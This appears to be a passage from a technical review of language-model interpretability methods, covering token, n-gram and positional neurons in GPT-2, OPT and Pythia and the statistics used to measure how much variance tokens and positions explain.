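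As Tipton points out, adjusted R² estimates how much variance the predictors explain in the population, while a held-out score measures how much of it a model fitted to a sample of a given size can predict. For n-grams, the adjusted share is therefore a better measure of how much a neuron depends on the last two tokens, provided that most bigrams occur often enough for the adjustment to be reliable, but the held-out score better measures how well an existing table would approximate the neuron.

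A bigram that never occurred in the table-building text has no entry at all. Back-off deals with this by using the entry for a shorter n-gram: the bigram when the trigram is too rare, and the single token when the bigram is too rare. A smoother version blends the two:

prediction = (n·m + k·m′) / (n + k)

Here m is the n-gram's mean activation over its n occurrences, m′ is the prediction from the shorter n-gram, and k sets how quickly the prediction moves from m′ to m as n grows. With k = 8, if a bigram's mean is 3 and the prediction from its last token is 1, the combined prediction is 1.4 when the bigram occurs twice and 2.92 when it occurs 200 times.

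This blending is a form of ridge regression, which shrinks uncertain coefficients. Tipton applied her formulas to a published study that predicted the personalities of 624 people from 1,821 measures of smartphone behaviour. The formulas implied that ordinary regression would not predict better than the sample mean, whereas ridge regression would. An n-gram table has the same difficulty because it has many quantities to estimate and few observations for most of them. Without back-off, trigrams can score lower than bigrams on new text, even though the true share of variance they explain can't be lower.

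To estimate how much variance n-gram labels would explain by chance, one can shuffle the labels among positions, recalculate the share, and repeat. *Reversed functional gradient in primate prefrontal cortex* used 10,000 shuffles to find the share of neural variance that task conditions would explain by chance. For text, pairing one document's activations with another document's tokens gives a better baseline because it keeps rare n-grams clustered. To test whether the preceding token explains any variance that the current token doesn't, one can shuffle preceding tokens only among positions with the same current token.

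### Where other measures give different results

The reduction in variance that Gurnee and colleagues calculated for yes-or-no labels is the same formula with only two groups. For a label that applies to a fraction β of positions, it is

1 − [(1 − β)·Var(a | no) + β·Var(a | yes)] / Var(a)

A label that depends only on the current token can't explain more of the variance than the token itself does. Gurnee and colleagues tried several hundred labels and also shifted them by one position to find neurons that respond to the previous token. A shifted label can explain more variance than the unigram table, but not more than the bigram table.

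The yes-or-no score can be far below the token share if a neuron responds to several unrelated tokens, as the invented neurons below show. The last column gives the number of tokens that account for at least 95% of a neuron's firings, a measure Voita and colleagues used to categorise neurons.

| Neuron | Token share | Best label for one token | Tokens covering 95% of firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 on one rare token, otherwise 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
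| Always fires on one rare token, with equal mean and standard deviation, otherwise 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Always 2 on ten tokens, each 0.5% of the text, otherwise 0 | 100% | 9.5% | 10 |
| A different positive value for each token in the vocabulary | 100% | usually low | thousands |
| Fires equally often and equally strongly on every token, depending on context | 0% | 0% | thousands |

Firing coverage can't separate the last two neurons, although a token table predicts one perfectly and the other not at all. The token share, for its part, gives a perfect detector only 50%. Suppose the detector's token makes up a fraction p of the text, and the activation on it has mean m and standard deviation s. Then

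S = (1 − p)m² / [(1 − p)m² + s²]

If m and s are equal and p is small, the share of variance explained is close to one half, because the table predicts exactly when the neuron fires but not how strongly.

A neuron can also get 50% because it is unreliable. If its activation on "weather" is 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, the mean and standard deviation are both 1. Its firing coverage is again one token, but it misses half the occurrences of that token. In a ReLU model, one can distinguish it from the perfect detector by replacing each activation with 1 if the neuron fired and 0 if it didn't, then recalculating the share. The perfect detector now gets 100%, while the unreliable neuron still gets about 50%.

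The squared correlation between a neuron's activation and its token's true mean activation equals the token share, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 25% of the variance. On new text, the squared correlation can differ from the share because correlation is unaffected by the scale of the predictions. For example, if a neuron has a mean of zero and a table predicts exactly double every activation, the correlation is 1 but the table explains none of the variance. Correlation with the position number can also be zero for a neuron that is active only in the middle of a text, a pattern that a table with one mean per position would capture.

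Token entropy measures how widely a neuron's activation is spread over the vocabulary. *TopK Language Models* (2025) adds up the activation on each token, divides each sum by the total and calculates the entropy of these proportions, which is low if a few tokens account for most of the activation. The entropy doesn't depend on how much the activation varies within a token. If D's standard deviation in the worked example rose from 1 to 3 while its mean stayed the same, the entropy would not change, but the token share would fall from 0.86 to 0.47. The proportions also make little sense for a gated neuron, whose positive and negative activations can cancel.

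### Running the model on a short context

In context truncation, which doesn't require a table, the researcher runs the model on only the last n tokens and compares the result with the run on the full text. Dooms and Wilhelm compared residual streams this way in GPT-2 small and concluded that three tokens were generally an adequate approximation. In a separate test, they compared the final vectors of 38,000 prompts with those the model produces for a start marker followed by a single token.

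The method has a large advantage for rare n-grams because one run gives an exact result, even if the n-gram never occurs in the sample. It also works for contexts of 20 or 50 tokens, which recur too rarely to be useful as table entries.

A truncated run, which gives the model only the token or short n-gram, measures something different from a conditional mean. The mean for "patients" averages over real contexts, many of them medical, so it would be raised in GPT-2's medical-text neuron even if the word itself contributed nothing. Running the model on "patients" alone removes the surrounding medical text, so an activation that stays high is better evidence that the token itself affects the neuron.

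The truncated activation can't predict activations in full texts better than the conditional mean does, because it too depends only on the n-gram. Suppose a neuron's activation on "weather" averages 2.0 in full texts, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and is 3.0 when "weather" stands alone. The mean squared error at that token is 0.25 for the conditional mean and 1.25 for the truncated activation. Truncation may therefore score poorly because removing the context shifts the activation by a constant amount, even if the token predicts the activation well.

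Some of that shift can come from the truncation itself. An attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, gives each available token a weight. These weights must add up to 1, so removing most of the tokens raises the weights of the rest. Suppose a head gives 0.90 of its weight to the start marker, 0.06 to distant tokens and 0.04 to the current token. If only the current token remains, its weight rises to 1, and the head adds 25 times as much of that token's information as before.

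Gurnee and colleagues note that heads often put all their attention on the start marker, which can effectively switch them off. In GPT-2 medium, the marker's contribution in the median head was 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. Keeping the marker prevents most of the distortion. In the example, the current token's weight then rises only from 0.04 to about 0.043.

Even with the marker kept, the current token moves from, say, position 600 to position 1, and a neuron may respond to the change of position. When n is greater than 1, the preceding tokens also lose their context, which changes the vectors that attention reads from them, and these changes can build up from layer to layer. One compromise is to keep the n-gram in its original position and put text from unrelated documents before it. Averaging over many such runs keeps attention closer to normal while breaking the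 usual link between "patients" and medical subjects, though the abrupt change of topic is unnatural.

Dooms and Wilhelm compared runs using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If all vectors share a large common component, any two will look similar. For example, if that component has length 3 and each vector adds an unrelated component of length 1, their cosine similarity is 0.9. Dooms and Wilhelm included a control that compared each prompt with its first token, and Lawson and colleagues subtracted the average vector before comparing layers. Even if the similarity remains high after such checks, a neuron may still behave differently because it depends mainly on the small part that differs, so it is better to compare individual neurons' activations directly.

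### Dividing variance between token and position

The token share and the position share can add up to more than 100% because the token carries some information about position. For example, some words are typical of the beginning of a sentence, and a full stop usually ends one. In one of the neurons that Bau and colleagues studied, position explained 77% of the variance and the token explained 48%.

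If these two figures are accurate, the overlap is at least 25 percentage points, so the token adds at most 23 points to what position explains, and position adds at most 52 points to what the token explains. In long texts cut from the middle of documents, tokens and positions should be much less closely related, so the overlap should be small.

To measure the overlap, one needs the share that token and position explain together. A full table isn't feasible: 50,000 tokens and 2,048 positions make 102 million combinations, about five times as many as there are positions in a sample of 20 million tokens. A practical alternative is to fit one value for each token and one for each position and add them:

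predicted activation = u(token) + q(position)

Adding a token term to a position term requires only about 52,000 values. The token's added contribution is the share of variance explained by this sum minus the share explained by position alone. Subtracting the token's share instead gives the contribution of position. The sum can't represent a neuron that responds to "weather" only near the beginning of a text. A table with an entry for each token in each of about a dozen position ranges would capture such a neuron, with far fewer entries than a table of every token at every position. Voita et al. and Gurnee et al. identified positional neurons by mutual information, which can't be added to a share of variance.

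Some published figures use a different denominator. The primate study reports partial omega squared, which divides the variance one factor explains by the sum of that variance and the unexplained variance, leaving out what the other factors explain. Suppose position alone accounts for 60% of a neuron's variance, the token alone for 20%, and 20% remains unexplained. The token's ordinary share is 20%, but its partial share is 50%.

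### Averaging over neurons

There are two common ways to calculate a single share for a layer with thousands of neurons. Averaging the neurons' individual shares gives every neuron the same weight. The pooled share is the neurons' total explained variance divided by their total variance, which gives more weight to neurons with larger variances.

Suppose that 99 neurons each have a variance of 0.01, of which the current token explains 90%, and one neuron has a variance of 100, of which the token explains 10%. Averaging the shares gives 89%, while dividing the total explained variance by the total variance gives a pooled share of 11%. The average measures how predictable a typical neuron is, and the pooled share comes closer to measuring how predictable the layer's activity is as a whole. However, the pooled share depends on how neurons are scaled. In a ReLU model, doubling a neuron's input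 weights and bias and halving its output vector quadruples its variance and so changes the pooled share, even though the model still computes the same function.

Multiplying each neuron's variance by the squared length of its output vector removes this dependence on scale. The result reflects how much each neuron's activity moves the residual stream, although it ignores the way neurons can reinforce or cancel one another. Comparing layers requires a separate total for each, because activations can be much larger in some layers than in others. Lawson and colleagues scaled their errors by the variance to keep the layers with the largest values from dominating.

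An average also doesn't show how the shares are distributed across neurons. A layer's average is one half if the current token explains half of every neuron's variance, but also if it explains all of the variance in half the neurons and none in the rest. A histogram of the individual shares distinguishes these two cases.

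## Finding neurons that fire on particular tokens and n-grams

A token table almost perfectly predicts the neurons at the top end of a layer's histogram. Voita and colleagues searched OPT models for such neurons by checking only whether each neuron fired, not how strongly. Their rule is strict, so the number of neurons that pass it is a lower limit on how many follow the current token.

### The 95% rule

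A token triggers a neuron if the neuron fires when that token is the current one. The procedure has three steps:

1. Find how many tokens it takes to account for at least 95% of the neuron's firings. Keep the neuron if the answer is one to five.
2. List every token on which the neuron fires at least 95% of the time.
3. Call the neuron a token detector if the listed tokens together account for at least 95% of its firings.

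Suppose a neuron fires 1,000 times in 5 million tokens of text (invented numbers):

| Current token | Occurrences | Firings | How often it triggers the neuron | Share of all firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "weather" | 700 | 690 | 98.6% | 69.0% |
| "Weather" | 200 | 196 | 98.0% | 19.6% |
| "climate" | 100 | 90 | 90.0% | 9.0% |
| All others | 4,999,000 | 24 | almost never | 2.4% |

Three tokens account for 97.6% of the firings, so the neuron passes step 1. Step 2 removes "climate" because it triggers the neuron only 90% of the time. The remaining two tokens, both forms of "weather", account for only 88.6% of the firings, so the neuron fails step 3. But the current token still explains about 95% of the variance in whether this neuron fires.

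A neuron that passes the rule must have a high token share, at least for whether it fires. If the trigger tokens are rare, this on/off share is roughly the product of the last two columns, summed over all tokens. For a detector, this is at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The share for the full activation can be lower, because how strongly the neuron fires may still depend on context.

A detector can respond to more than five tokens, because the limit in step 1 applies only to the tokens needed to reach 95% of the firings, and rarer tokens can still qualify in step 2. Voita and colleagues list seven tokens for one detector in layer 10 of OPT-66b, including "school", "Schools", "schooling" and the fragment "chool". Another detector in the same layer fires on eight forms of "he", "him" and "himself". Most detectors respond to variants of a single word.

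### How many detectors there are

OPT-66b has 5,351 token detectors. According to *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022), the model has 64 layers with 36,864 feed-forward neurons each, or 2,359,296 in total. Detectors therefore make up about 0.23% of its neurons.

That percentage slightly understates the support for the hypothesis that neurons track tokens, because Voita and colleagues studied n-grams in the lower half of the network, where many neurons are dead. Detectors make up 0.45% of the neurons in that half. Even if 70% of the neurons in each of those layers were dead, which is probably too high, detectors would be only 1.5% of the neurons there that ever fire.

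Larger OPT models have more detectors, which makes sense because they have more neurons. The 125-million-parameter model has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, according to the table of model sizes in *μ-MoE* (2025). Its total of 36,864 neurons equals the number in just one of OPT-66b's 64 layers, so a neuron dedicated to "weather" takes up 64 times as large a share of the smaller model.

Detectors are rare, but together they cover more than 10,000 tokens, around a fifth of OPT's vocabulary. No layer covers more than about 1,500, so at least seven layers must contribute. Voita and colleagues found that each layer mostly covers tokens that no lower layer covers. They compare this to an ensemble, in which layers work side by side on different parts of the vocabulary instead of each refining the previous layer's result.

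This division is possible because the token's embedding remains in the residual stream. A detector in layer 10 can read "school" from the stream without relying on detectors in the first nine layers. Voita and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which removing or reordering a transformer's layers did little damage, as one would expect if neighbouring layers often work independently.

The number of covered tokens does not measure how much of a text triggers a detector. A few hundred common tokens make up a large part of ordinary English, so covering "he" accounts for far more text than covering "schooling". Even 10,000 rare tokens could make up only a small part of the model's input.

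### Detectors that write against their own trigger

For over 80% of token detectors, the output vector points away from the tokens that trigger the neuron. A random vector would point away from a given token about half the time. In the "school" detector, the output vector raises the scores of "girl", "boy" and "district", which can follow "school". The tokens whose scores it lowers most are all forms of "school".

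Removing the current token from the stream would help the model predict the next one. At the start, the stream at each position contains the current token's embedding. At the end, the model scores every possible next token by comparing the stream with that token's vector. GPT-2 uses the same table of vectors at both ends, so whatever remains of the embedding of "school" raises the score for a second "school". If the remainder added 4 to that score, it would multiply the odds of "school school" by e⁴, or about 55. If a detector then subtracted 3, the odds would rise by a factor of only about 2.7.

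The output vectors suggest that the model subtracts information about the current token from the residual stream. Before this finding, the usual view was that this information was only obscured as later layers added information about what comes next. The subtraction may also contribute to the division of labour between layers, because once a detector in layer 5 has removed much of "weather" from the stream, neurons in layer 10 have less of it to detect.

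However, the evidence comes from the neurons' weights. The method compares a neuron's output vector directly with the vectors used to score the next token, but a detector in layer 10 of OPT-66b is followed by 54 more layers, which may change its contribution. A more direct test would be to switch off the "school" detector and check whether the model then gives a higher probability to a repeated "school".

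Detectors may also remove more than the exact token they detect. The detector for "he" and "him" lowers the scores of several forms of "his" the most, even though "his" is not one of its triggers. Perhaps its output vector removes a property that all these pronouns share.

A similar pattern appears in GPT-2 neurons that are not token detectors. Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all neurons that fire very often have output vectors nearly opposite to their input weights, so when one fires, it weakens the pattern it matched. These neurons lie mainly in the first quarter of the network. Gurnee and colleagues do not fully understand this result, but it suggests that removing information from the stream is common in early layers.

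### Token neurons that appear in separately trained models

Gurnee and colleagues first asked whether training the same kind of model again from new random weights produces the same neurons. They used five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different starting weights. They ran all five on 100 million tokens from the Pile and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in each of the others.

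For each neuron, they took the highest correlation in each of the other four models. With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match will have a fairly high correlation by luck alone. They therefore repeated the search with random mixtures of each layer's neurons and subtracted the result:

excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures)

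Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a cut-off they say has no special justification. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal. The share was similar in Pythia 160M and higher in GPT-2 small, at 4.16%. Universal neurons tended to have consistent matches across models, with the correlation in the best-matching model on average only 0.105 higher than in the worst-matching one.

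Universal neurons fire rarely but strongly, as one would expect of detectors, because their pre-activations are usually negative and occasionally very large. The pre-activations of other neurons usually follow an approximate bell curve.

Gurnee and colleagues used their yes-or-no labels to determine what universal neurons respond to. The most common type was the unigram neuron, which fires almost only on one word or word fragment. Most unigram neurons are in the first two layers. A related type responds most strongly to a single letter and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Such neurons exist for 18 of the 26 letters.

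Many unigram neurons have near-duplicates in the same model. Some differ subtly, for example in how they respond to "on" as a separate word, at the start of a longer word or in the middle of one. Very few have almost identical weights. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence that the apparent duplicates may respond to different rare inputs, or may detect the same token with independent errors that partly cancel when the model adds up their outputs.

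Near-duplicate neurons make it hard to interpret the effect of switching one off. If three neurons detect "on", removing one may change very little, even though the model relies on the group. Because of near-duplicates, there can also be many more detectors than distinct words detected.

Shifting the labels by one position revealed many neurons that respond to the previous token, like the one that fires after a comma. Most of them were in layers 4 to 6.

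A table of single tokens would explain little of the variance in these neurons' activations. It would explain a little for the comma neuron, because words such as "and" and "but" often follow commas. A bigram table would explain almost all of that neuron's variance. A researcher who calculated only the share explained by the current token might conclude that the neuron responds to something complicated.

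Unigram neurons are the most common type among the GPT-2 neurons that develop in all five models, but this group makes up only about 1.3% of GPT-2 medium, so the results don't show how common unigram neurons are overall. The remaining neurons could include many that respond to single tokens in one model and have no close counterpart in the others.

### Why use neurons to represent single tokens?

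A neuron that depends only on the current token seems redundant. The embedding table can hold any vector for each token, so it could already contain whatever the neuron adds. After failing to find neurons that respond to particular prefixes and suffixes, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that the model did not need them because the embedding already contained the information.

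GPT-2 has many unigram neurons, which is evidence against this as a general rule. Gurnee and colleagues propose that the embedding does not contain all the information the model needs about a token, and that unigram neurons provide an "extended" embedding with a higher capacity. These neurons don't add entries to the residual stream, so the extra capacity is in how much information the model can store about each token.

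This could help in at least two ways. First, GPT-2 uses the same table to embed tokens and to score the next token, so adding a property to the table because it is useful in later layers might distort those scores. A neuron can add the property after the embedding lookup instead. Second, a neuron that fires on all four forms of "on" adds the same output vector each time, which gives later layers a common signal for the word. Pythia has separate tables for reading and predicting tokens, so if sharing one table were the main reason for unigram neurons, they should be less common there.

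An extended embedding adds information about the token, while Voita and colleagues found that detectors remove it. A neuron can do both at once, because its output vector can subtract the direction that identifies "school" and add directions that represent the word's meaning or likely continuations.

### Detectors for bigrams and trigrams

Voita and colleagues also counted how many bigrams and trigrams account for 95% of each neuron's firings. These counts are lower in larger models. To find trigram detectors, they used the same three steps as for tokens, but allowed up to 50 trigrams in step 1 instead of five tokens. Larger models have more trigram detectors, and the detectors in each layer mostly cover trigrams that earlier layers don't cover. The number of covered trigrams rises sharply at 30 billion parameters. They see this as a sign that larger models can represent more kinds of patterns.

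The rule is less reliable for trigrams than for single tokens because most trigrams are rare and the rule, as Voita and colleagues describe it, has no minimum number of firings. For example, a neuron that responds to legal disputes might fire 40 times in the sample, each time on a different trigram that occurs only once. Those 40 trigrams would account for all of its firings, and each would trigger it 100% of the time. The neuron would therefore count as a trigram detector, although it doesn't respond to any particular phrase.

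Some token detectors will also count as trigram detectors. If a token occurs 50 times or fewer in the sample, it can end at most 50 different trigrams, so any neuron that reliably detects it passes both versions of the rule.

Live neurons in larger OPT models fire less often, so both problems probably inflate the counts most in the largest models and could explain part of the sharp rise at 30 billion parameters. Checking the listed trigrams on new text would show how much of the rise they explain. The token rule is safer because most tokens occur many times in 5 million tokens of text. For example, if the legal neuron fires on a few occurrences of "the", it fails step 2.

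Language models' predictions also resemble those of n-gram tables. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) used a word's frequency, its n-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to its context to explain up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities that models assign to words. But a model could produce these output probabilities without a separate neuron for each n-gram.

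### Reading a compound word from several neurons

No model has enough neurons to give every useful phrase its own. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion bigrams, but Pythia 6.9B has only 524,288 feed-forward neurons. Even if only one bigram in a thousand is worth recognising, the useful ones outnumber the neurons by almost five to one. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* examined how Pythia models represent phrases despite this shortage.

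Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 compound words, such as "social security", "prime factors" and "blood pressure", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. They picked them from the thousand most common word pairs in the Pile's test set, leaving out pairs in which either word made the other too easy to guess. For each compound, they aimed to collect 10,000 short texts of 24 tokens:

- 2,000 that ended with the compound, such as "social security";
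- 4,000 that ended with its first word and a different second word, such as "social media";
- 4,000 that ended with its second word after a different first word, such as "national security".

They recorded the activations at the last token and trained classifiers to recognise the compound. Each classifier could use only a small number of neurons, k. When k is 1, the classifier amounts to a cut-off on a single neuron's activation.

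Many single neurons identified a compound almost perfectly, as a bigram detector would, but each one also fired on a huge variety of unrelated n-grams when Gurnee and colleagues ran it on ordinary text. For example, one neuron in the second layer of Pythia 70M responded both to "prime factors" and to "International Coven", the beginning of "International Covenant". The original test did not reveal this because its negative examples always shared a word with the compound.

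When Gurnee and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens for the neuron's strongest activations, 16 of the top 20 were on the fragment "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only those examples might have wrongly labelled the neuron a detector for German words about beauty.

Several neurons of this kind can together identify a phrase even when each one alone is ambiguous. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer of Pythia 1B that respond to "social security" but mostly not to other phrases containing just one of the two words. Each neuron also fires on unrelated inputs, sometimes more strongly than on "social security". The sum of the three activations was almost always higher for "social security" than for any other combination of tokens they observed.

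Each of the three neurons in Pythia 1B distinguishes "social security" from phrases that share one of its words, so each must respond to the combination rather than to a single word. A sum of neurons could also identify the compound if one neuron fired whenever the previous token was "social" and another whenever the current token was "security". Only "social security" would activate both, and neither neuron would need to respond to unrelated phrases.

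A neuron can recognise a combination because of its bias. Let x be 1 if the previous token is "social" and 0 otherwise, let y be the same for "security", and suppose the pre-activation is

10x + 10y − 15

The neuron's pre-activation is −5 when only one of the words is present, so it stays off, and 5 when both are, so it fires. A neuron that responds to many such combinations needs large input weights and a large negative bias, so that partial matches do not activate it. Gurnee and colleagues measured the product of weight size and bias in all seven Pythia models they studied and found that this pattern was much stronger in the first quarter of the layers. They take this as a sign that early layers use superposition the most.

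The individual neurons are still meaningful units. For each compound, Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 best neurons in a layer with the 50 best random mixtures of neurons. The single neurons recognised the compound better. If the information were spread evenly across the layer, a random mixture should have done about as well as a single neuron.

### Why detector counts understate the effect of n-grams

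Superposition works particularly well for n-grams because only one bigram can end at each position. Even if a neuron responds to thousands of bigrams, no two of them can activate it at the same position.

An idealised layer might have 4,096 neurons, with each bigram activating three of them to a value of 1 and no two bigrams sharing more than one neuron. The activations of the three neurons for "social security" then sum to 3 when that bigram appears, and to at most 1 when any other bigram appears. Later layers can recognise "social security" by checking whether the sum exceeds 2.

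Each bigram takes up three pairs of neurons, and no two bigrams can use the same pair. The layer has 4,096 × 4,095 / 2, or about 8.4 million, pairs, so it can represent up to about 2.8 million bigrams, compared with 4,096 if each bigram had its own neuron. At that maximum, each neuron fires on about 2,000 bigrams.

The arrangement would fail if several bigrams could occur at the same position. Three of them might each activate one of the neurons for "social security", producing a sum of 3 even though the phrase was absent. Properties such as the language and subject of a text can occur together, so a model has more reason to represent them with separate neurons.

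A search for bigram detectors in this idealised layer would find none, even if it allowed up to 50 bigrams per neuron, even though a bigram table would explain 100% of the variance in the layer's activations. Similarly, a neuron that always fires on twenty unrelated, equally common tokens and on nothing else fails the 95% rule, although the current token completely determines when it fires.

So neither the count of 5,351 detectors in OPT-66b nor superposition establishes how much the current token influences the other 99.77% of neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* shows that early neurons respond to many n-grams, but it doesn't measure how much of the variance in their activations those n-grams explain. A neuron that fires on 2,000 bigrams might also fire in other circumstances, such as throughout a text on a certain subject.

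Voita and colleagues found more n-gram detectors in larger OPT models, while Gurnee and colleagues found that larger Pythia models needed about as many neurons to recognise a compound word as smaller ones. These results may not conflict, because the largest Pythia model in the study has 6.9 billion parameters and the number of covered trigrams in OPT rises sharply at 30 billion.

### Larger and newer models

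*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how these patterns change with model size. It compares neurons across the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen 2.5 families, in models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. Two neurons in different models match if each is the other's most highly correlated partner on about 10 million tokens of text. This test has no minimum correlation, unlike the one for universal neurons in GPT-2, so weaker matches can pass.

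The number of matched neurons grows as the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons therefore has about three to five times as many matches, and the matched share falls to between a third and a half of what it was. Untrained random networks had very few matches and no consistent trend, which suggests that the growth doesn't come just from having more neurons to search.

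Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which features compete for neurons. The features that most improve predictions get mostly dedicated neurons, and the rest share neurons in superposition. As a network grows, the number of features with dedicated neurons rises, but more slowly than the total number of neurons. If token detectors follow the same pattern, a model larger than OPT-66b would have more than 5,351 of them, but they would make up an even smaller share of its neurons.

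As models grow, the effect of each matched neuron's output vector on token scores also becomes concentrated on fewer tokens. This is consistent with an increase in token detectors but does not confirm it, because a neuron that promotes only a few tokens may respond to a wide range of inputs.

Repeating the search for token detectors in a model such as Qwen 2.5 would require a new definition of firing, because its neurons are gated. One could apply the 95% rule separately to large positive and large negative activations and report how the count changes with the threshold. Counting neurons whose token share exceeds 90% would require no firing threshold, and would also include neurons that respond to dozens of unrelated tokens.

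## Finding neurons that follow position in the text

While counting dead neurons in OPT, Voita and colleagues noticed some neurons that fired only at the first few positions of a text, whatever its content. No list of tokens or n-grams describes such a neuron, so the team searched the OPT models for positional neurons, whose firing depends mainly on the current token's position in the text.

### Mutual information with position

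The search used texts of the full 2,048 tokens, so that every position occurred equally often. For each neuron, Voita and colleagues recorded how often it fired at each position p, written f_p, and how often it fired overall, written f. The mutual information between firing and position is

I = (1/2048) · Σ [f_p · log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) · log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f))]

where the sum runs over all positions. It measures how much knowing the position reduces the uncertainty about whether the neuron fires. If the neuron fires equally often everywhere, I is zero. Neurons that scored above 0.05 counted as positional.

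When position completely determines firing, every f_p is either 0 or 1, and the formula reduces to −f·log f − (1 − f)·log(1 − f). No neuron with the same overall firing rate can score higher. The invented neurons below show what this means for a fixed threshold, using natural logarithms, which give the score in nats:

| Neuron | Mutual information | Variance in firing that position explains | Passes? |
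|---|---|---|---|
| Fires at exactly half the positions | 0.69 | 100% | yes |
| Fires only at the first 20 | 0.055 | 100% | yes |
| Fires only at the first 10 | 0.031 | 100% | no |
| Fires only at the first | 0.004 | 100% | no |
| Fires a third of the time in the first half of the text and two-thirds of the time in the second | 0.057 | 11% | yes |

A neuron that fires only at the start of a text must fire at 18 or more positions to pass, so the test can miss the kind of neuron that prompted the search. Voita and colleagues don't give the base of their logarithm. With base 2, the minimum would be 12 positions, and the neuron that fires at the first 10 would still fail. The test also passes the last neuron in the table, although that neuron's firing depends mostly on something other than position.

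Dividing each score by the highest possible score at the neuron's firing rate would fix both problems. The first four neurons would then get 100% and the last one 8%.

The score is also slightly too high on average, because f_p varies between positions by chance even when position has no effect. For a neuron that fires reasonably often, the excess is about 1/(2M) nats with M texts. That is 0.0005 nats for a thousand texts, but about 0.05 for ten, which is as large as the threshold.

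Voita and colleagues compared how neurons fire on Wikipedia text, mathematics problems and computer code. Programs often begin with import statements, so a neuron that responds to those would look positional in code but not in encyclopedia articles. A neuron that fires over the same range of positions in all three kinds of text is much more likely to follow position itself.

### Oscillating and broader patterns

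Voita and colleagues sorted the neurons that passed into four types:

- Oscillating neurons switch between firing and silence over several ranges of positions.
- Some neurons always fire in one range and never in another, without oscillating. Most of these switch once, at a particular position.
- Some reach only one of the two extremes. Such a neuron might never fire before position 500 and then fire at some later positions but not others, depending on the text.
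- The rest fire more often at some positions than others, but have no range where they always or never fire. They usually have the lowest mutual information.

Each type has a strong and a weak form. In the first three types, a strong neuron's firing rate is exactly 0 or 1 over the relevant ranges, while a weak neuron's rate is only close to those values. A table of positions almost perfectly predicts when a strong oscillating neuron fires. For a neuron with only one extreme, the table might perfectly predict the silent stretch but be little use for predicting the rest.

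In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, ten strong oscillating neurons have nearly the same firing ranges, but shifted so regularly that together they cover every position without redundancy. These ten make up only 0.3% of the layer's 3,072 neurons.

Suppose each neuron in such a group alternates between firing for 100 positions and staying silent for 100, and each starts 10 positions after the previous one. Every 10 positions, some neuron switches on or off, so the combination of active neurons gives the place within the 200-position cycle to within 10 tokens. The combination repeats every 200 positions, so the model would also need neurons that fire only before or after a certain point to tell the cycles apart. The small OPT models have many of these.

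### What changes in larger models

Oscillating neurons are the most common positional type in OPT models below 6.7 billion parameters, and the larger models have none. Between 13 and 66 billion parameters, the neurons that reach both extremes also disappear, and neurons with one extreme become more important. Although all of these models receive an explicit position vector for every token, Voita and colleagues suggest that the larger ones rely less on absolute position and more on something more meaningful.

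The fixed threshold may exaggerate this trend, because live neurons in larger OPT models fire less often. A neuron that fires 1% of the time can score at most 0.056, so it passes only if position determines its firing almost completely. But the threshold probably doesn't explain the loss of oscillating neurons, which have to fire over a sizeable part of the text.

Within a model, the amount of positional information rises and falls twice, once in roughly the first third of the layers and again in the rest. Dead neurons and n-gram detectors are also common in the first third. The later layers have many positional neurons, but their patterns are weaker. Voita and colleagues hypothesise that the model first uses position to detect shallow local patterns and later to handle longer contexts.

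### Training with and without position encoding

Language models can learn about position even without position encoding. To find out whether positional neurons are involved, Voita and colleagues trained two 125-million-parameter models on OpenWebText, one with position encoding and one without. The dataset had 3 billion tokens, compared with 180 billion for the original OPT models, and each model trained for 300,000 batches.

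The model without position encoding also developed many strong positional neurons, but no oscillating ones. Its neurons mostly had broader patterns, such as firing only before or only after a certain position.

The model can get this information from the causal mask, which prevents attention from looking at later tokens. Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to every token it can see. The start marker then gets a weight of 1/10 at position 10 and 1/20 at position 20, so its contribution to the residual stream shrinks as the text goes on. A feed-forward neuron that fires only when that contribution is above some level would fire only near the beginning. The same signal is much less useful for separating position 1,000 from position 1,010, where the weights are 0.00100 and 0.00099. This could be why the model learned broad ranges but not the finely spaced oscillating patterns.

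Oscillating neurons also take a long time to develop. Voita and colleagues examined the model with position encoding after 50,000, 150,000 and 300,000 training batches. It had strong positional neurons at all three points, but oscillating ones only at the last. Comparisons between models of different sizes should therefore account for the number of training updates. If the larger OPT models were trained on the same amount of text in larger batches, they received fewer updates, which might partly explain their lack of oscillating neurons.

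### Positional neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues applied the same mutual-information test in their study of universal neurons in GPT-2. They also found neurons with a variety of positional patterns, concentrated in layers 0 to 2. Positional neurons are therefore not limited to OPT or to ReLU models, and some develop again when the model is retrained from new random weights. The narrower range of layers may be a real difference from OPT, or it may result from looking mainly at neurons that recur across models.

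GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, and Gurnee and colleagues point out that this vector could directly supply whatever a positional neuron writes to the residual stream. It would also do so more consistently, because a neuron's activation at a given position varies a little from text to text. It is therefore unclear why the model has positional neurons, and the same question arises for neurons that detect single tokens. An extended embedding might explain both, but nobody seems to have tested this for position.

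### Do these neurons fit the key-value memory view?

Geva and colleagues describe a neuron as having a key that matches patterns in the text and a value that favours certain next tokens. Strong positional neurons don't fit either part of this description. They fire at the same positions regardless of the text, and Voita and colleagues report that these neurons' output vectors do not seem to correspond to meaningful sets of next tokens.

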